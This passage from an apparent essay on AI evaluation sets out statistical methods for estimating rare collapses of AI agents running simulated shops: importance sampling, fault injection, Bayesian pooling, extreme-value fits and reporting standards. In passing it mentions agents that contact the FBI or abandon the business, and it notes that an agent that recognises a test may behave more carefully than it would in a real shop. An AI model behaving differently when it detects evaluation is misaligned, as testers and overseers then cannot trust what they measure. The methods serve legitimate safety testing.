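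For an agent running a shop, the bank balance could be just as misleading a measure of how close the agent is to collapse. The agent that contacted the FBI still had $476, and a healthy agent may have spent most of its cash on stock. The more successful groupings in the text experiment used the model's internal activity, which outside testers can't see in most commercial models.

A perfect measure would be the probability of eventual collapse from each state. But at the start of the run, that probability is what testers want to estimate, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

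### Making the model worse on purpose

Another way to see more failures is importance sampling, which means altering the model so that it fails more often, then correcting for the change. If a result has probability p under the original model and q under the altered one, each occurrence in the test counts as p/q occurrences.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Yang and colleagues changed the model's weights instead. In the setting where their results were easiest to verify, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even counting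 the training of the altered model. But the largest model in those tests had only about 2.6 billion parameters.

These results are unlikely to carry over to a year of running a shop. A run's weight is the product of the p/q ratios for every token, so small differences compound. If the ratio were 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps, the run would get a weight of about 21,000, and a few runs could determine the whole estimate. A Vending-Bench run has millions of tokens. Testers also need access to the model's internals. It is easier to make the shop's problems more frequent without changing the model.

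### Causing late deliveries deliberately

Engineers call deliberately causing faults to test a system fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that some faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies fault injection to AI agents and traces the practice to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in the company's own systems. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects wrong content, delays and badly formatted results into agents' tool calls, and states in its subtitle that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance".

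Tests like these show how agents cope once something has gone wrong. To estimate a collapse rate, testers also need to know how often that happens.

Suppose that testers simulate 200 orders and make half of them arrive late. The agent collapses after 10 of the 100 late orders and none of the others, a raw rate of 5% per order. If only 2% of orders are late in normal trading, each collapse after a late order gets a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04:

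10 × 0.04 / 200 = 0.2% per order

At 50 orders a year, that is a 9.5% chance of collapse. If 4% of orders were normally late, it would be 18%. The natural frequency of late orders therefore matters as much as the agent's behaviour, and in a simulation the designers choose such frequencies. In E-Commerce Bench, for example, more than a quarter of the suppliers are frauds. A shop owner could replace these numbers with figures from their own order records, which makes fault injection especially useful for applying a test to a real shop.

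The estimate covers only collapses caused by late deliveries. Even if none of 100 punctual orders is followed by a collapse, the risk could still be as high as about 3% per order. At that rate, more than 75% of runs with 50 such orders would collapse. Testers still need ordinary runs to look for other causes.

In Angell and colleagues' formal version of this condition, the altered model must be able to produce everything the real one can. Likewise, a fault that testers never inject and that never occurs in their runs adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

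An injected fault may also differ from a natural one. A real supplier might warn the agent about a delay, or a storm might delay every supplier at once. If faults are so frequent that the agent recognises the test, it may become more careful than it would be in a real shop.

### Borrowing evidence from other models

Pooling uses results from related models to improve the estimate of one model's collapse rate. It relies on Bayesian statistics, in which testers start with a prior, a description of which rates they consider plausible before they see any runs.

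A convenient choice is the beta distribution, which has two settings, a and b. They act roughly like a earlier collapses and b earlier clean runs. After some real runs, the average estimate is:

(a + collapses) / (a + b + runs)

A uniform prior makes every collapse rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, so a and b are both 1. After no collapses in five runs, the estimate is 1/7, or 14%. It is this high because the uniform prior has an average of 50%, and five runs are too few to bring the estimate close to zero.

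| Prior | Estimate after 0 of 5 | Estimate after 0 of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 14% | 1.6% |
| Weaker version (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Optimistic, average 5% (a = 1, b = 19) | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Pessimistic, average 40% (a = 4, b = 6) | 27% | 5.7% |

With five runs, the estimated collapse rate ranges from 4% to 27% on the same evidence, depending on the prior. Because the prior determines most of the estimate, a report that gives the estimate without the prior is incomplete.

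A hierarchical model reduces this freedom by estimating a and b from a group of AI models. In E-Commerce Bench, 14 of 18 models had no bankruptcies in five runs, three had two, and one had four. A beta distribution that matches the average and spread of those results has a ≈ 0.15 and b ≈ 1.24. For a model with no bankruptcies, the estimated bankruptcy rate then falls from 14% to 2.4%, and its upper limit falls from 39% to 13.5%. For a model with two bankruptcies, the estimate is 34%, compared with the 40% observed.

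This calculation treats a and b as known exactly. With only 18 models, both are considerably uncertain. A full hierarchical analysis would include that uncertainty, so its upper limit would probably be higher.

A more serious problem is that pooling assumes testers have no reason to expect one model to be riskier than another. Claude Opus 4.8 would have been a bad candidate for pooling because Anthropic had removed business training that its predecessor received. Pooling old and new models would also pull their estimates towards each other and hide some of the improvement the test is meant to find. An analysis comparing generations should estimate a separate average for each.

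Researchers have already used these methods for ordinary benchmark scores. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) fits such a model to accuracy on several tasks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses one for repeated tests of a single system, including tests of how much its performance varies with prompt wording. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stops testing once the Bayesian interval is narrow enough, so that testers don't waste runs on questions they can already answer.

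In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a borrowed prior predicts new results. They chose a prior from public benchmark results and updated it with at most 31 outcomes from a new benchmark. The squared error of the resulting forecasts was 24.6% lower than that of always guessing 50%. That baseline is easy to beat, and good predictions of ordinary successes don't show that the method works for rare collapses.

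### Extrapolating from the worst results

Extreme-value theory describes how the largest or smallest results in a sample behave as the sample grows. Testers can use it to fit a curve to the worst results they have seen, then extend the curve to estimate how likely worse ones are.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict whether models would produce harmful answers after release. For each of several hundred questions, they measured p, the probability of a harmful answer, and converted it to a score:

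score = −log(−log p)

They fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Extending the line gave a forecast for the worst question in a much larger set. From 900 questions, they forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

A ninefold error would be a poor result for a shop owner. In one of the misuse tests, the forecast was too low 34% of the time across all sample sizes, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that a forecast based on ten values is sensitive to which questions are sampled.

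The method would be much less reliable for final bank balances. Suppose an agent's ordinary runs average $10,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000, but in 2% of runs it declares the business closed in the first month and ends with under $500. The chance that 100 runs include no such collapse is 13%. A curve fitted to 100 runs without a collapse would describe only good and bad years of trading, and would put the probability of a balance below $500 at almost zero. Ordinary bad years contain no information about the collapse because it comes from a different process.

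Including a few collapses wouldn't solve the problem, because a single curve would then have to describe two unrelated kinds of result.

Jones and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by measuring a probability for each question, which can reveal some risk even when a single answer is harmless. Testers could do the same for a shop by estimating the chance of collapse from each of several hundred saved states, then fitting the curve to those probabilities. They would still miss any failure that begins in a kind of state they never saved.

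*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such fits mislead. Zhou measured how quickly very toxic answers from one model became rarer as toxicity increased, with and without noise added to the input. With 2,000 prompts, a standard measure of the tail's shape differed by 0.28 between the two conditions, almost three times the smallest difference Zhou had decided to count. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The fits to the smaller sample had passed a statistical check.

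Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 1,570 results in the worst 5% for each model, which means about 31,400 results per model in total. If each result were a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol, which costs $104, that would cost about $3.3 million per model.

Balances also have a floor. Zhou found that toxicity scores, which can't go above 1, bunched up near that limit and made the estimated shape meaningless until he transformed them. Results from collapsed shops could bunch up the same way near zero or just under the starting balance.

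A safer model isn't necessarily easier to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that safety training can lower all of a model's risk scores by the same factor without changing the shape of the tail, so a forecast may still underestimate the worst case.

Extreme-value fits seem the least suitable of the five methods for a benchmark with a few expensive runs. Branching and fault injection are more promising because they produce new evidence about how collapses happen.

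### A minimum reporting standard

Most of these methods need details that benchmark reports often omit. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) criticises tests of long tasks for emphasising overall success rates and giving little insight into how failures arise. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes the lack of any uncertainty measure as part of the status quo in AI evaluation.

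Benchmark developers should publish the result of every run, even those they exclude. For a simulated business, the result should include the final balance, the last day observed, the last day with a sale and the reason the run ended. Full transcripts would be better, but even this one line per run would let readers draw survival curves and pool results across models.

Testers should also define a collapse before they see any results. As the FBI run and the $9,000 scam showed, the same run can count as a collapse under one reasonable definition but not another, so a tester who chooses the definition afterwards can make a model look better or worse. One workable rule would be to count a run as a collapse if the agent goes bankrupt, or if it makes no sales and orders no stock for the last 30 days even though it could afford stock. Whoever reads the transcripts should not know which model produced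 them.

Each collapse count needs the number of runs and an interval, such as "0 of 5, 95% upper limit 45%", and the ± figures on a leaderboard need a definition. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals and suggests claiming a difference only when two models' intervals don't overlap. That rule is strict for small samples. With a uniform prior, the intervals for 0 of 5 and 4 of 5 are about 0.4% to 46% and 36% to 96%, so they overlap even though Fisher's test gives p just below 0.05.

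Finally, testers should keep the harness, reasoning effort, memory limit and run length the same for each generation of a model. If they have to change the harness, they should rerun the older model on the new harness. They should also run the old and new models on the same several random seeds, so that neither model gets an easier market and the result doesn't depend on a single simulated year.
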